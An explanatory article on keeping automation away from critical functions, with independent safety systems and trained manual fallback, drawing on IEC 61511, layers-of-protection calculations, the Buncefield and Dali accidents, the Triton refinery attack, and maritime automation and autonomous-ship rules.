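# Limiting automation to non-critical functions, with trained people as the fallback, in ships, aircraft and industrial plants

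## What does it mean to keep automation away from critical functions?

Limiting automation to non-critical functions, with trained people as the fallback, is a way to contain the harm an automatic system can do when it fails. Engineers practise it on ships, in aircraft and in industrial plants such as refineries and power stations. They sort functions by how bad a failure would be, keep protective and alternate controls independent of the automation, and train crews to take over by hand. The practice is decades older than the current wave of machine learning, and plant owners and regulators now have to decide whether it still works when the controller is a trained model.

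A critical function is one whose loss or malfunction could directly lead to death, serious injury or loss of the vehicle or plant. Steering a ship is critical, unlike dimming the lights in the mess. Each sector has its own term for such functions. The US Coast Guard's rules for automated ships, *Vital System Automation* (1988) in the Code of Federal Regulations, use the word "vital". Their list of vital systems includes propulsion, steering, fire-fighting, protection against flooding, and the generators that supply vital equipment.

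### A tank of petrol

A storage tank can illustrate most of the other ideas. A pipeline feeds petrol into the tank, and a sensor measures the level. A controller compares the reading with the level the operator has set, and opens or closes a valve on the fill line accordingly. The sensor then measures the new level, and the process repeats. This repeating cycle, in which a controller reads sensors, decides, and moves a valve, rudder, throttle or other actuator, is called a control loop. The primary control system is the system that runs the equipment in normal operation, usually automatically or from a distance.

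If the sensor sticks at half full, the controller leaves the valve open and the tank overflows, even though every other part works. Designers therefore add a safety system, a separate automatic system that acts only when the equipment crosses a limit, to bring it to a safe state. In the version in *Separating process control and safety systems*, an article in the trade magazine Control Engineering, the safety system has its own level sensor, logic and valve to stop the inflow. The manual fallback, which backs up both systems, consists of the controls, procedures and trained people that let a crew run or stop the equipment without the primary control system. Takeover is the step in which a person notices a problem, understands it and takes control from the automation.

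British guidance for fuel depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, applies this by setting heights on the tank wall. Routine filling stops at the normal fill level. A high alarm sits above that and takes its signal from the ordinary gauge. Higher still, a separate sensor sounds a further alarm or, preferably, shuts off the flow automatically. The overfill level is at the top, and beyond it petrol escapes or the tank suffers damage. Each gap between these heights must be at least the rate of rise multiplied by the time it takes to stop the flow. If the level climbs one centimetre a minute, and an operator needs 25 minutes to notice the alarm, work out what has gone wrong, walk to a hand valve and close it, the alarm must sit at least 25 centimetres below the next level up.

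The guidance carries out recommendations that followed a fire at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, where the whole arrangement was in place and failed. According to *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators of major industrial hazards, Tank 912 began taking a delivery on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge reading went flat while the petrol kept rising. The gauge's three alarms all relied on that reading, so none of them could sound. An independent switch higher up should have closed the inlet valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers seem to have mistaken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring more than 40 people but killing no one, and started a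 fire that burned for five days.

The three alarms were not independent. Systems are independent when a failure in one cannot also disable the system meant to guard against that failure. A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several protections at once, and duplicate equipment alone does not rule it out. Control Engineering gives the example of a tank that someone replaces with a smaller one without updating the settings. Two level sensors can then both have the wrong range, even if they use different technologies and different people calibrated them.

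A safe state is a condition, such as shut down, stopped or holding position, in which the hazard is under control. The tank is in a safe state when no more petrol is going in. The Code of Federal Regulations gives preferred states for ship's equipment after a failure. A burner's fuel valve should close, but propulsion speed and propeller pitch should stay as they are, since a ship that suddenly loses thrust may be worse off than one with a faulty speed controller. Some industrial processes also cannot simply stop. HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes protection that only has to isolate the plant or cut its power from protection that has to keep doing something, such as supplying emergency cooling. The second kind depends heavily on power and other utilities, and one utility failure can disable several protections at once.

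### Two designs under one phrase

"Non-critical automation" is a loose phrase, and people use it for two designs that have little in common.

One meaning is exclusion, where automation stays off the critical function altogether or only advises the people who run it. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance for critical infrastructure owners from the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, gives an example. A predictive model has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. It cannot open a breaker or stop a machine, and staff decide whether to follow the recommendation.

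The other approach is layering, in which automation runs the critical function and an independent safety system and a manual alternate back it up. The Coast Guard's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations take this approach. Any vital system under automatic or remote control must have an effective primary control system, a manual alternate, instruments and, where the rules call for them, safety controls and alarms. The crew must be able to reach the manual alternate easily, use it after the primary system has failed, override the automatic controls from it, and operate from it for prolonged periods. The rules allow the propulsion plant to be automated, and are meant to make a ship with automated vital systems as safe as one whose crew operate those systems directly.

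Layering is common in practice. A refinery under computer control, a ship whose engines are controlled by a lever on the bridge and an airliner on autopilot all use automation for functions whose failure could kill people. Calling such automation non-critical is a mistake, and a risky one if it leads anybody to take less care over the primary system. HSE notes that in plants, a poor control system triggers the safety system more often, which raises the overall chance of an accident even if the safety system is no worse.

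Many protective functions are also automatic, because people are too slow. On a ship's main boiler, the fuel valves must close within four seconds of the automatic detection of an unsafe condition, such as dangerously low water. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) design criterion requires a nuclear power station's protection system to start the appropriate systems automatically, including those that control the reaction. WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Report* describes a breakdown of part of the western North American grid, in which automatic equipment disconnected some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. Events moved too quickly for any manual correction during the trip, and customers of several utilities still lost power for hours.

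Another objection to putting a person in the protective layer, besides speed, is reliability. According to HSE, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. They may be able to claim one in a hundred if they take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under the British fuel-storage guidance, an operator is therefore unlikely to have a place in an overfill prevention system above safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four grades for how reliably a safety function must work. In a layered design, then, the person often acts after the machine. For instance, once an automatic safety trip has stopped a piece of ship's equipment, somebody has to reset the trip by hand before the equipment can run again.

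The distinction matters more once the automation includes a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, treats AI inside a safety function separately from AI-controlled equipment guarded by a safety function without AI. The second case is layering, with a learned model as the primary control system. CISA and ASD's ACSC lean towards exclusion for the most sensitive work, saying that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They do not rule out active control by AI, but they want limits on it where no human is in the loop, and a way to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. The fallback for a learned controller may therefore be another automatic controller,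 perhaps with a simple checker, called a runtime monitor, that decides when to switch.

### Three premises

Both designs work only if people can correctly judge in advance which functions are critical, the layers fail independently, and people can take over in time. The following sections test these assumptions against the rules, the accidents and the experiments.

Judging criticality involves both formal rules and opinion. Aircraft engineers, for example, assign each function a development assurance level according to the worst effect of its failure. British inspectors, however, often visit plants whose owners have not finished their risk assessment. Under HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, an instrumented system in such a plant counts as performing a safety function if the inspector thinks its action helps to prevent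 an event that could reasonably cause serious or significant injury, ill health or environmental damage. This is a sensible default, but it is still a guess about events that have not happened, and the explosion at Buncefield was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from the knowledge of the time.

A correct judgement about which functions are critical can also become wrong when people change how they use equipment. The containership Dali lost power on 26 March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the report by the NTSB, the US accident investigators, describes a pump meant for flushing fuel pipes during maintenance. The crew were using it to feed fuel to two of the generators, which made it critical. It had no standby and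 did not restart by itself after a blackout, so the generators ran short of fuel and the ship blacked out a second time. Control room staff at Buncefield had similarly come to rely on the alarms during filling, so a warning device had in effect become part of the routine.

The Dali also shows how hard it can be to choose a safe state in advance. Its main engine shut down automatically when the cooling water pressure fell, in line with the classification standards in force when the ship was built. Stopping may well be right for an engine without cooling water, but the NTSB found that it was dangerous for a ship close to a bridge.

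An operator and an automatic trip protect a plant much better if they fail independently. By HSE's figures, a designer may claim at best one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, for an ordinary control system. Suppose the operator misses one such failure in ten and the trip misses one in a hundred. If the two are independent, designers can multiply the figures, and an accident should happen about once in 11,000 years. But if a shared fault, such as a bad setting or botched maintenance, disables both the operator's alarm and the trip in one in a hundred of these failures, the interval drops to roughly 1,000 years. The shared fault then accounts for most of the risk, and improving either layer on its own will barely help.

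The US Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear plants to report any single cause that disables two independent channels of a system designed to shut down the reactor or remove its heat. The rule rightly covers procedural errors as well as broken parts. At Buncefield, a sticking gauge and a missing padlock were physically unrelated faults, but they were linked by the way people looked after the equipment. The gauge had stuck intermittently since August without an effective response, and nobody who installed or ran the switch understood what the padlock was for. Keeping automation out of critical functions also requires independence. A computer that handles only non-vital work can still interfere with vital work if both share hardware, so the Coast Guard requires such shared systems to give the vital work priority.

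The fuel-storage guidance divides the operator's response into detection, diagnosis and action, and any of these can use up the time available for takeover. At Buncefield, about two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the first petrol spilling, which would have been ample if anyone had known. The Dali's crew knew the power had failed but had too little time to respond. They took 58 seconds to restore low-voltage power by hand after the first blackout, which the NTSB judged timely. With the breakers in automatic mode, it would have taken 10 seconds. Automatic mode would not have prevented either blackout, but it would have given the crew longer to try to recover propulsion.

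Training is the usual remedy for slow or mistaken takeovers, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Even operators who keep those skills may be slow to act. According to the fuel-storage guidance, a walk-through with operators gives only the minimum response time, so planners should add an allowance for uncertainty, poor communications and hesitation. For example, an operator may hold back from shutting down a transfer for fear of criticism afterwards.

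## How do industrial plants separate process control from protection?

IEC 61511 is an international standard for the automatic systems that bring an industrial process to a safe state. It covers oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and non-nuclear power stations. It limits the protection that engineers may credit to a controller, an automatic trip or an operator. The first edition came out in 2003, and India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), expanded the rules on ordinary control systems and added a requirement to assess security risks.

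Under the standard, engineers should first try to make the process itself safe. Under the accompanying guidance, *IS/IEC 61511-2*, they should also have reasons that would satisfy a regulator if they choose instruments over a traditional device such as a relief valve. Where they do need instruments, the standard distinguishes the primary control system, called the basic process control system, from the safety instrumented system. The basic process control system keeps the process within its normal range. The safety instrumented system includes everything from the sensor that detects the danger to the valve that ends it.

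Each job the safety system does is a safety function, for example protecting a reactor from overpressure by shutting the inlet valves. Designers have to specify the measurement, the limit, the action and the time allowed. "Shut off the steam" is too vague, according to the guidance. One plant may only need the flow cut below 10% within a minute, while another may need a tight seal within seconds. Designers should also leave out steps that are merely convenient, such as those that speed up a restart, because every extra part makes the function's reliability harder to demonstrate.

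The control system may also help protect the plant. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of one of the committees that develop the standard, gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the safety system cuts off the fuel. But relighting a furnace is slow and expensive, so many companies delay the cutoff and have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first, which often gives operators time to restore the flow. This makes the plant safer, and companies want credit for it in their risk calculations, some of which the standard allows.

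### Why the two systems have separate parts

Clause 11.2.4 of the safety standard requires the control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the company builds the control system to that standard too. Engineers generally give the two systems separate sensors, wiring, valves or other final devices, and logic solvers (the computers or sets of relays that trigger those devices).

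Suppose one level sensor serves both the controller and the trip, and it fails with a false low reading. The controller opens the fill valve to raise the level, and the trip does nothing because it receives the same reading. *IS/IEC 61511-2* allows a shared sensor only if the sensor's self-checks catch enough dangerous failures and the safety system can still act in time. In practice, these conditions are difficult to meet even at safety integrity level (SIL) 1. From SIL 2 upwards, designers normally need separate sensors.

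Sharing a valve causes the same problem, because neither system can close it if it sticks open. If the two systems do share a valve, the safety system's command must override the controller's. Designers usually ensure this with a small electrically operated valve that cuts the power at the actuator. Wiring matters most for trips that need power to act, because a technician could disconnect such a trip without anyone noticing.

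Some sharing of data between the safety and control systems is helpful. A safety sensor can send a copy of its reading through an isolator to the control system, which can compare it with the reading from its own sensor to reveal a fault in either. The isolator keeps a fault in the control system from reaching the safety system.

Separation also helps with routine changes. Engineers change control settings far more often than safety settings, and separate logic lets them do so without rechecking the safety functions. If they put ordinary functions into the safety system, clause 11.2.2 requires all hardware and software that could harm a safety function to meet the rules for the highest SIL in that system.

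Separate control and protection systems can still fail together if their equipment is alike. Using identical equipment in both guards against random breakdowns, but a design flaw may affect both. Different equipment reduces that danger, though maintenance staff are more likely to make mistakes with devices they do not know. The guidance accepts identical equipment up to SIL 3, provided engineers look for common causes of failure and reduce them. It also warns that different equipment can fail together. For example, two pressure sensors from different makers may clog at the same time if they connect to the process in the same way.

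### Grades and ceilings

Most safety functions go months or years without having to act. The standard grades them by their average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function does not work when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
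| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete safety function, so an excellent sensor can't make up for a poor valve. Under the standard, companies should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because that performance is hard to achieve and maintain. They should consider changing the process or adding layers of protection instead.

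Two identical safety systems reduce risk by less than the product of their separate reductions. *IS/IEC 61511-2* describes a system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Multiplying the factors for two such systems gives about ten million, but the guidance rejects that figure because both may share a faulty specification, a programming error or a frozen air line. Pairing one of them with a simple relay system, which has a factor of about 130, gives a theoretical 430,000. This plan is more credible because the two designs differ, although the guidance still expects the real factor to be somewhat lower.

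The figures also depend on tests finding hidden faults and leaving the equipment working. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff at Buncefield had left the independent switch effectively inoperable after testing it. Calculations from component failure rates would not have revealed this, and according to the standard, engineers can assess many such systematic causes only by judgement.

The standard limits how much reliability engineers can claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not built to the standard. When a failure of the control system could cause an accident, clause 8.2.2 forbids engineers to assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application of Layer of Protection Analysis*, convert this to 0.0876 failures a year, which most companies round to 0.1. When the control system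 serves as a protective layer, the 2003 edition requires the claimed risk reduction to be below a factor of 10, while the 2016 edition also allows exactly 10.

The failure-rate ceiling follows from how the standard defines SILs. For functions that work continuously, it measures them in dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 begins at one per 100,000 hours. A company that claimed a lower rate for an ordinary control loop would in effect be claiming a SIL without meeting the requirements for one.

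In another Kenexis recording, Marszal says engineers complain about this clause more than any other, and agrees that its figure is usually pessimistic. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, more than most operators see. Marszal still accepts the ceiling because people can switch a loop to manual, or alter it, without formal change control. The British guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, keeps the ceiling even where a site's own records look better. The ceiling is best read as a limit on trust in loosely managed equipment, and it may not suit a learned controller because it is a figure for conventional control loops.

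Splitting a loop into parts does not get around the limit of ten dangerous failures per million hours. In an example from Chambers and Pearson, the sensor fails dangerously 3.5 times per million hours, the logic 1.5 times and the valve 5 times. Each rate is below the limit, but together they add up to it.

The 2016 edition also restricts how often engineers can count the same control system in one accident sequence. The system may count as one protective layer if its own failure starts the sequence, or as two if something else does. In the furnace example, a failed flow controller, a high-temperature alarm and the automatic turn-down may all depend on the same processor. A company could then count the alarm or the turn-down as a protective layer, but not both. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support the limit. They show that two layers that share only a processor can still reduce risk by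 a combined factor of 100, but three cannot reach 1,000.

### A worked calculation

Engineers combine these figures in a layers-of-protection analysis. They choose one harmful event and list the failures that could start it, each with a yearly frequency. They multiply each frequency by the probability that every layer in its path fails, add up the results, and compare the total with a target. Some countries set numerical limits on risk to the public, but the United States does not, so companies there choose their own.

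In a simple example, a petrol tank has a target of one accident every 10,000 years, and the only failure that can start an accident is in the level control loop, which fails once every 10 years on average. The operator misses the high-level alarm one time in 10, and a separate SIL 2 trip, at the weakest end of its band, fails one time in 100.

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The tank barely meets its target. If the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller and that sensor fails, the alarm cannot sound, so the operator's chance of missing the danger rises from 0.1 to 1.

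0.1 per year × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

This is one accident in 1,000 years, ten times the target rate. The company can give the alarm its own sensor or improve the trip until it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the most reliable end of the SIL 2 band.

The second calculation assumes that every failure of the control loop is a sensor failure, which is too pessimistic. In Chambers and Pearson's figures, the sensor accounts for 35% of the loop's dangerous failures. If the operator kept full credit for the other 65%, the result would be about 0.0004 a year, still four times the target. But that credit would require an alarm that bypassed the controller's logic and a way to stop the flow without the controller's valve, which accounts for half of the loop's dangerous failures.

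Some analysts have counted an alarm as protection even though it relied on the gauge whose failure started the problem. After Buncefield, British fuel companies had to work out how much overfill protection their tanks needed. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill of fuel storage tanks* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of their studies in detail and found that they inconsistently treated links between the starting failure and the layers meant to stop it. British guidance published later that year explicitly gives no credit for an alarm from a failed gauge. Chambers and Pearson then reviewed studies that companies submitted in response to the guidance and found that some still claimed credit for such alarms.

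People can also fail together. In one study that Chambers and Pearson describe, an operator read the tank gauge and a colleague checked the level by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each person an error rate of one in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Human-factors specialists at HSE regard one in 1,000 as a very low error rate for an operator and want strong evidence for any such claim. Two colleagues at one site are also unlikely to err independently. If the second check added nothing, which is possible according to the guidance, the analysts' result would be 1,000 times too optimistic. Chambers and Pearson do not say how many studies contained each error, so their paper does not show how common these mistakes are.

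### When an operator's response counts

An operator's response to an alarm can therefore be a real layer, but an alarm on its own is only part of one. The British guidance counts the whole chain: the alarm, the operator, the screen or panel, any communication between staff, and the valve or pump that ends the danger. Taken together with *IS/IEC 61511-2*, it sets roughly these conditions:

- The alarm's sensor is neither part of the failed control loop nor part of the safety system.
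- The operator can stop the process with equipment that the original failure has not disabled.
- There is enough time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and finish doing it.
- The company has written down the correct response and trained operators in it.
- The company can check that the arrangement still works, including the people, for instance through exercises and observed drills.

The communication link can be easy to overlook. At one site that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, ships delivered kerosene and ethanol to storage tanks. Each tank had an independent high-level alarm that sounded in the control room and on the jetty. To stop a transfer, the operator had to contact the ship and staff on site, who would stop the ship's pumps and close the valves. A credible failure rate for this layer of protection has to include failures of the radio or telephone and errors by the people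 contacted.

The same operator can count as protection in some scenarios but not in others. If a tank gauge fails, the operator who was relying on it may well respond to a separate alarm. If the accident began because that operator forgot to stop the transfer, there is much less reason, under the British guidance, to assume a good response a few minutes later. The guidance also gives no separate credit for reminders that operators set for themselves near the end of a transfer, because these are part of ordinary control, even though they may make the operator more reliable.

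Safety assessments normally credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, which matches the usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any response credited with more than that as part of a safety instrumented system. The whole chain, from sensor to human response to valve, must then meet IEC 61511. Even for a factor of 10 or less, HSE expects more documentation, training and testing than for a general alarm.

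The one-in-ten failure rate is also an average, and operators' performance varies more than that of valves. Chambers and Pearson list time of day, fatigue, illness, stress and overreliance on colleagues among the reasons, and they warn that a long-term average may be a poor guide to any particular shift. A company that needs the operator's tenfold risk reduction to reach its target has little margin when an operator performs worse than average.

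### The dispute over integrated systems

Suppliers now sell products that link or combine control and protection. *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance for plant owners from an industry group called the 61508 Association, describes four designs. In an air-gapped design, each system has its own controllers, networks and engineering computers, often from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a simple data link between the two systems. An integrated design keeps separate logic solvers but puts them on a shared network, sometimes with one workstation for programming both. A common design runs control and protection in the same logic solver. By 2017 integrated designs were spreading, but shared logic solvers were still rare.

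There are good arguments for integrating control and protection. An owner who buys the two systems from different suppliers usually can't prove that both design teams haven't made the same mistake. A single supplier knows both designs, so it can deliberately use different hardware and software in each and have an outside body certify the result. The controllers can still be installed in different places so that one fire does not destroy both. Some integrated designs also detect more of their own faults.

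One objection to integrated systems is that certification covers the product but not how a plant uses it. The same engineers may program, modify and maintain both control and protection, and make the same wrong assumption in each. The 61508 Association therefore recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate design teams, which presumably reduces the saving from integration. A shared workstation needs access controls to prevent accidental changes to the safety functions. The Association also considers that cyber risk grows with integration.

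Many control systems have a second controller on "hot standby", ready to take over if the main one fails. Vendors often call this redundancy, but Marszal objects that the standby takes over only if the system detects the failure, so a main controller with an undetected fault stays in control. The 2016 edition does not accept a hot standby as independent of the main controller, because the two share circuitry, software and the switching mechanism.

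The value of separate equipment therefore depends largely on what could make control and protection fail together. A carefully designed integrated product may protect against faults in the electronics as well as two unrelated products do, or better. Separate equipment gives some protection against faults that people introduce during programming and maintenance, even in a badly managed plant, whereas an integrated system depends more on the owner's discipline. A shared logic solver is the hardest design to justify, because control code changes often and may run on the same processor as the safety code. The Association's comparison is qualitative and gives no failure rates for any of the designs, so it does not show how much the difference matters in practice.

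### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers breached the protective layer of the Petro Rabigh refinery complex in Saudi Arabia. E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline on the evening of 4 August. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Investigators later found malware, now known as Triton, in the refinery's safety equipment. According to the FBI, it was designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely.

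The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged* alleges that an employee of a Russian state research institute and others gained the ability to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. It says the malware caused a fault, and the safety systems responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. The refinery reached a safe state because the attack went wrong and the equipment stopped the process when it developed a fault. A more competent attack might have left the safety system appearing to work until the plant needed it.

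Triton is a single case, so it provides little evidence on whether integrated plants are easier to attack than others. But it undermines the layers-of-protection calculation's assumption that failures happen by chance. If an attacker disables the trip in the tank example, the trip's probability of failure becomes 1 and the accident rate rises to 0.01 a year, 100 times the target. If the attacker also makes the control loop fail on purpose, the starting frequency becomes meaningless. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required companies to look for security weaknesses in their safety systems, a year before the shutdown at Petro Rabigh.

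A manual shutdown switch may offer some protection here if it does not depend on the safety system's logic solver. *IS/IEC 61511-2* tells designers to specify any such independence at the start. Operators would still need a reason to use the switch, and those at Petro Rabigh had no sign that anything was wrong.

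## What must a ship be able to do under manual control?

Operators who lose control of a refinery unit can usually shut it down, but a ship that loses its engine or steering keeps moving and may hit another ship, a reef or a bridge. Maritime rules therefore require that the crew be able to keep steering and running the engine by hand, as well as to stop.

### The Coast Guard's rules

The US Coast Guard's automation rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, apply mainly to powered ships of at least 500 gross tons that the Coast Guard certifies. A vital system must have a primary control system and a manual alternate. It also needs an automatic safety trip if a failure could immediately cause serious damage, a complete breakdown, a fire or an explosion.

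Manual control can be power-assisted under these rules. An engineer who opens a hydraulic valve with a lever is controlling the engine by hand, even though the valve might not move without hydraulic pressure. The manual alternate protects the ship if the automation fails, but it can still depend on pumps and electricity.

The primary controls, alternate manual controls, safety controls and alarms for a vital system must be independent of each other. A single failure in the controls, alarms or instruments must not prevent the crew from keeping the system running or restoring it, so an interruption is allowed. The rules on sensors are less strict than those in IEC 61511, the industrial standard, because a ship's control and safety systems may share most of their sensors. The main exceptions are the sensors that an automatic propulsion control uses to measure speed, propeller pitch or direction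 of rotation. The manual stop for each propeller's engine must be physically separate from every other system.

When a remote propulsion control fails, it must hold the last speed and direction of thrust while alarms sound on the bridge and in the engine room. The ship keeps going until somebody takes control at the engine or shuts it down. At 15 knots the ship covers about 2.3 kilometres in five minutes, so how quickly an engineer can reach the engine matters a great deal near land.

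Automatic trips can put a ship in danger, as happened on the Dali. The Coast Guard forbids an automatic trip that would stop the ship's propulsion if limiting the machinery to a safe operating range would be enough. Other automatic propulsion trips may act only when keeping the machinery running could cause serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion. The bridge may have a temporary override for some of these trips, so an officer can keep the engine running to save the ship, even at the risk of damaging the engine. No override is allowed for trips that act when an engine runs too fast or loses lubricating oil pressure.

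The manual alternate control for propulsion must be at the engine and able to override every remote and automatic control. It needs its own instruments and a way to receive orders from the bridge. It must also be suitable for prolonged use, though the rules don't specify how many hours. Designers must submit an analysis of how the propulsion and safety controls could fail, which should cover how the crew would notice each failure and what they could do about it. Once a programmable system has been through its verification tests, nobody may change its control or alarm logic without approval from the Coast Guard's inspection officer. Refinery staff can often change an ordinary control loop with much less formality.

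### Steering from the stern

The Coast Guard's automation rules leave most steering details to other US regulations. The main international rules are in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The Dutch government publishes the current English text on Overheid.nl as *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974* (1974).

If the bridge controls stop moving the rudder, a crew member goes to the steering gear compartment near the stern, disconnects the bridge controls and works the steering gear from there, following orders from the bridge. SOLAS requires controls in the compartment, a means of disconnecting the bridge controls and a communication link with the bridge. The rudder angle indicator on the bridge must also be independent of the steering controls, so that the bridge crew can still see the rudder's position if those controls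 fail.

Ships generally also need an auxiliary steering gear, unless the main gear has at least two identical power units and meets certain other conditions. The auxiliary gear can be much weaker. At full speed, the main gear must be able to move the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other within 28 seconds. The auxiliary gear must be able to move it from 15 degrees on one side to 15 degrees on the other within 60 seconds, at half speed or 7 knots, whichever is faster. A crew using the auxiliary gear may therefore have to slow down to keep control of the ship.

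Large rudders are too heavy to move without power. If the shaft that turns the rudder must be more than 230 millimetres thick, an alternative power supply has to start automatically within 45 seconds. This supply must last at least 30 minutes on ships of 10,000 gross tons and over, and 10 minutes on smaller ones. That may be long enough to get clear of immediate danger, but it is shorter than the prolonged manual operation the Coast Guard expects of other vital systems. Tankers of 10,000 gross tons and over generally have to regain steering within 45 seconds of a single failure in the hydraulics that drive the rudder. If the hydraulic systems are interconnected, the leaking one must be isolated automatically, so recovery depends partly on automation.

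SOLAS also limits reliance on the autopilot. In heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous conditions, the crew must be able to switch to manual steering immediately, and a qualified helmsperson must be ready at all times to take over. A responsible officer must make or supervise the change. The crew must test manual steering after using the autopilot for a long time and before entering waters that require special caution. The Danish Maritime Authority has adopted these rules for Danish ships.

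The crew must also check the steering gear within 12 hours before departure, although Danish ships on short regular voyages may do it weekly. They must hold an emergency steering drill at least once every three months, which includes controlling the rudder from the steering gear compartment and talking to the bridge. Someone who serves on board for four months might take part in only one drill. The rule sets no time limit for regaining control, so a slow drill can satisfy it.

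SOLAS has similar requirements for engines, and New Zealand included one in its 1989 *Maritime Safety Regulations*. The crew had to be able to control all machinery essential to the ship's safe operation from a local position, even if any part of the automatic or remote controls failed. Only people in the engine room or its control room could transfer control of the engines to or from the bridge.

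### Engine rooms with nobody in them

Local control is useful only if someone can reach the machine. Engineers used to stand watch beside the engine. Remote controls and alarms let them move to a control room, and later leave the machinery unattended for part of the day. Canada's rules, in Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces*, cover ships that keep at least one engineer on watch in a remote control room and ships whose machinery is controlled and monitored from the bridge, with no engineers on watch in the engine room. International rules for periodically unattended engine rooms took effect in September 1984.

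The automation in an unattended engine room must handle failures until an engineer arrives. Under the Coast Guard's rules, backup machinery and power sources must take over automatically, and the electrical plant must restore power within 30 seconds without using the emergency generator. The Dali's crew took almost twice as long to restore power manually. If nobody acknowledges an alarm within the time an engineer should need to reach the control room, another alarm summons help. The controls for fighting an engine-room fire must be outside the engine room. Before leaving the plant unattended, the crew must complete and log a checklist that includes fire and flooding hazards. These measures make routine failures safer, but people must still deal with the failures that the automation could not handle.

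Owners can also use automation to justify a smaller crew. The Coast Guard accepts this only if the remaining crew can handle every operation, including emergencies such as a fire or a control system failure. It also considers the maintenance programme and how reliable the equipment is during a trial period. If the equipment proves unsafe or unreliable, the owner must repair or replace it, or the ship's manning will change. The Hong Kong Marine Department says SOLAS requires every ship with a periodically unattended engine room to carry documents showing that it is fit to operate that way. The department also calls for special attention to the ship's safe manning certificate and its records of emergency machinery drills.

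The Coast Guard's automation rules set no minimum number of people for manual fallback, though a bad failure can require several at once. After a blackout at night, one person may have to navigate while others steer from the stern, work the engine controls and restore power at the switchboard. Keeping just the steering gear compartment and the local engine controls manned around the clock takes six people working eight-hour shifts. A smaller crew may manage for an hour but not for a day, even if every control works and everyone knows how to use it.

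The people who remain can also receive more alarms than they can handle. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, plans to set standards for managing alarms in engine control rooms, because operators may be overwhelmed in a critical situation, and expects to finish them by 2028. DNV, a classification society (a company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them), describes the plan in *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

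### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) contains the first global rules for ships that can operate by remote control or on their own. The IMO adopted it in May 2026, and governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including those that still carry a crew for other work. According to the preamble, existing rules are based on having a minimum crew on board, and autonomy will require "some adjustment to the accepted norms regarding onboard manual intervention and control".

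Every ship under the code should have a human master with the means to intervene. The master may be ashore in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time. The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should always be able and prepared to take over from the automation, and should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they do. The override for the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.

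Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires, with additional training in remote operation. If a ship also has people on board, they and the remote operators should practise for emergencies together. Operators ashore should have only tasks that can be done safely from there. However, governments may count experience in a remote centre as sea service when seafarers renew their certificates, so some remote operators could go years without handling a ship from on board.

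One centre may run several ships. The code sets no limit on the number of ships per operator, but each ship needs its own document listing the people required to run it safely, and the centre needs an approved plan for sharing the watches. If a government has approved operators to control one ship, it may have to review that approval when the centre adds a second. This is sensible because a storm or a failure at the centre could affect all its ships at once.

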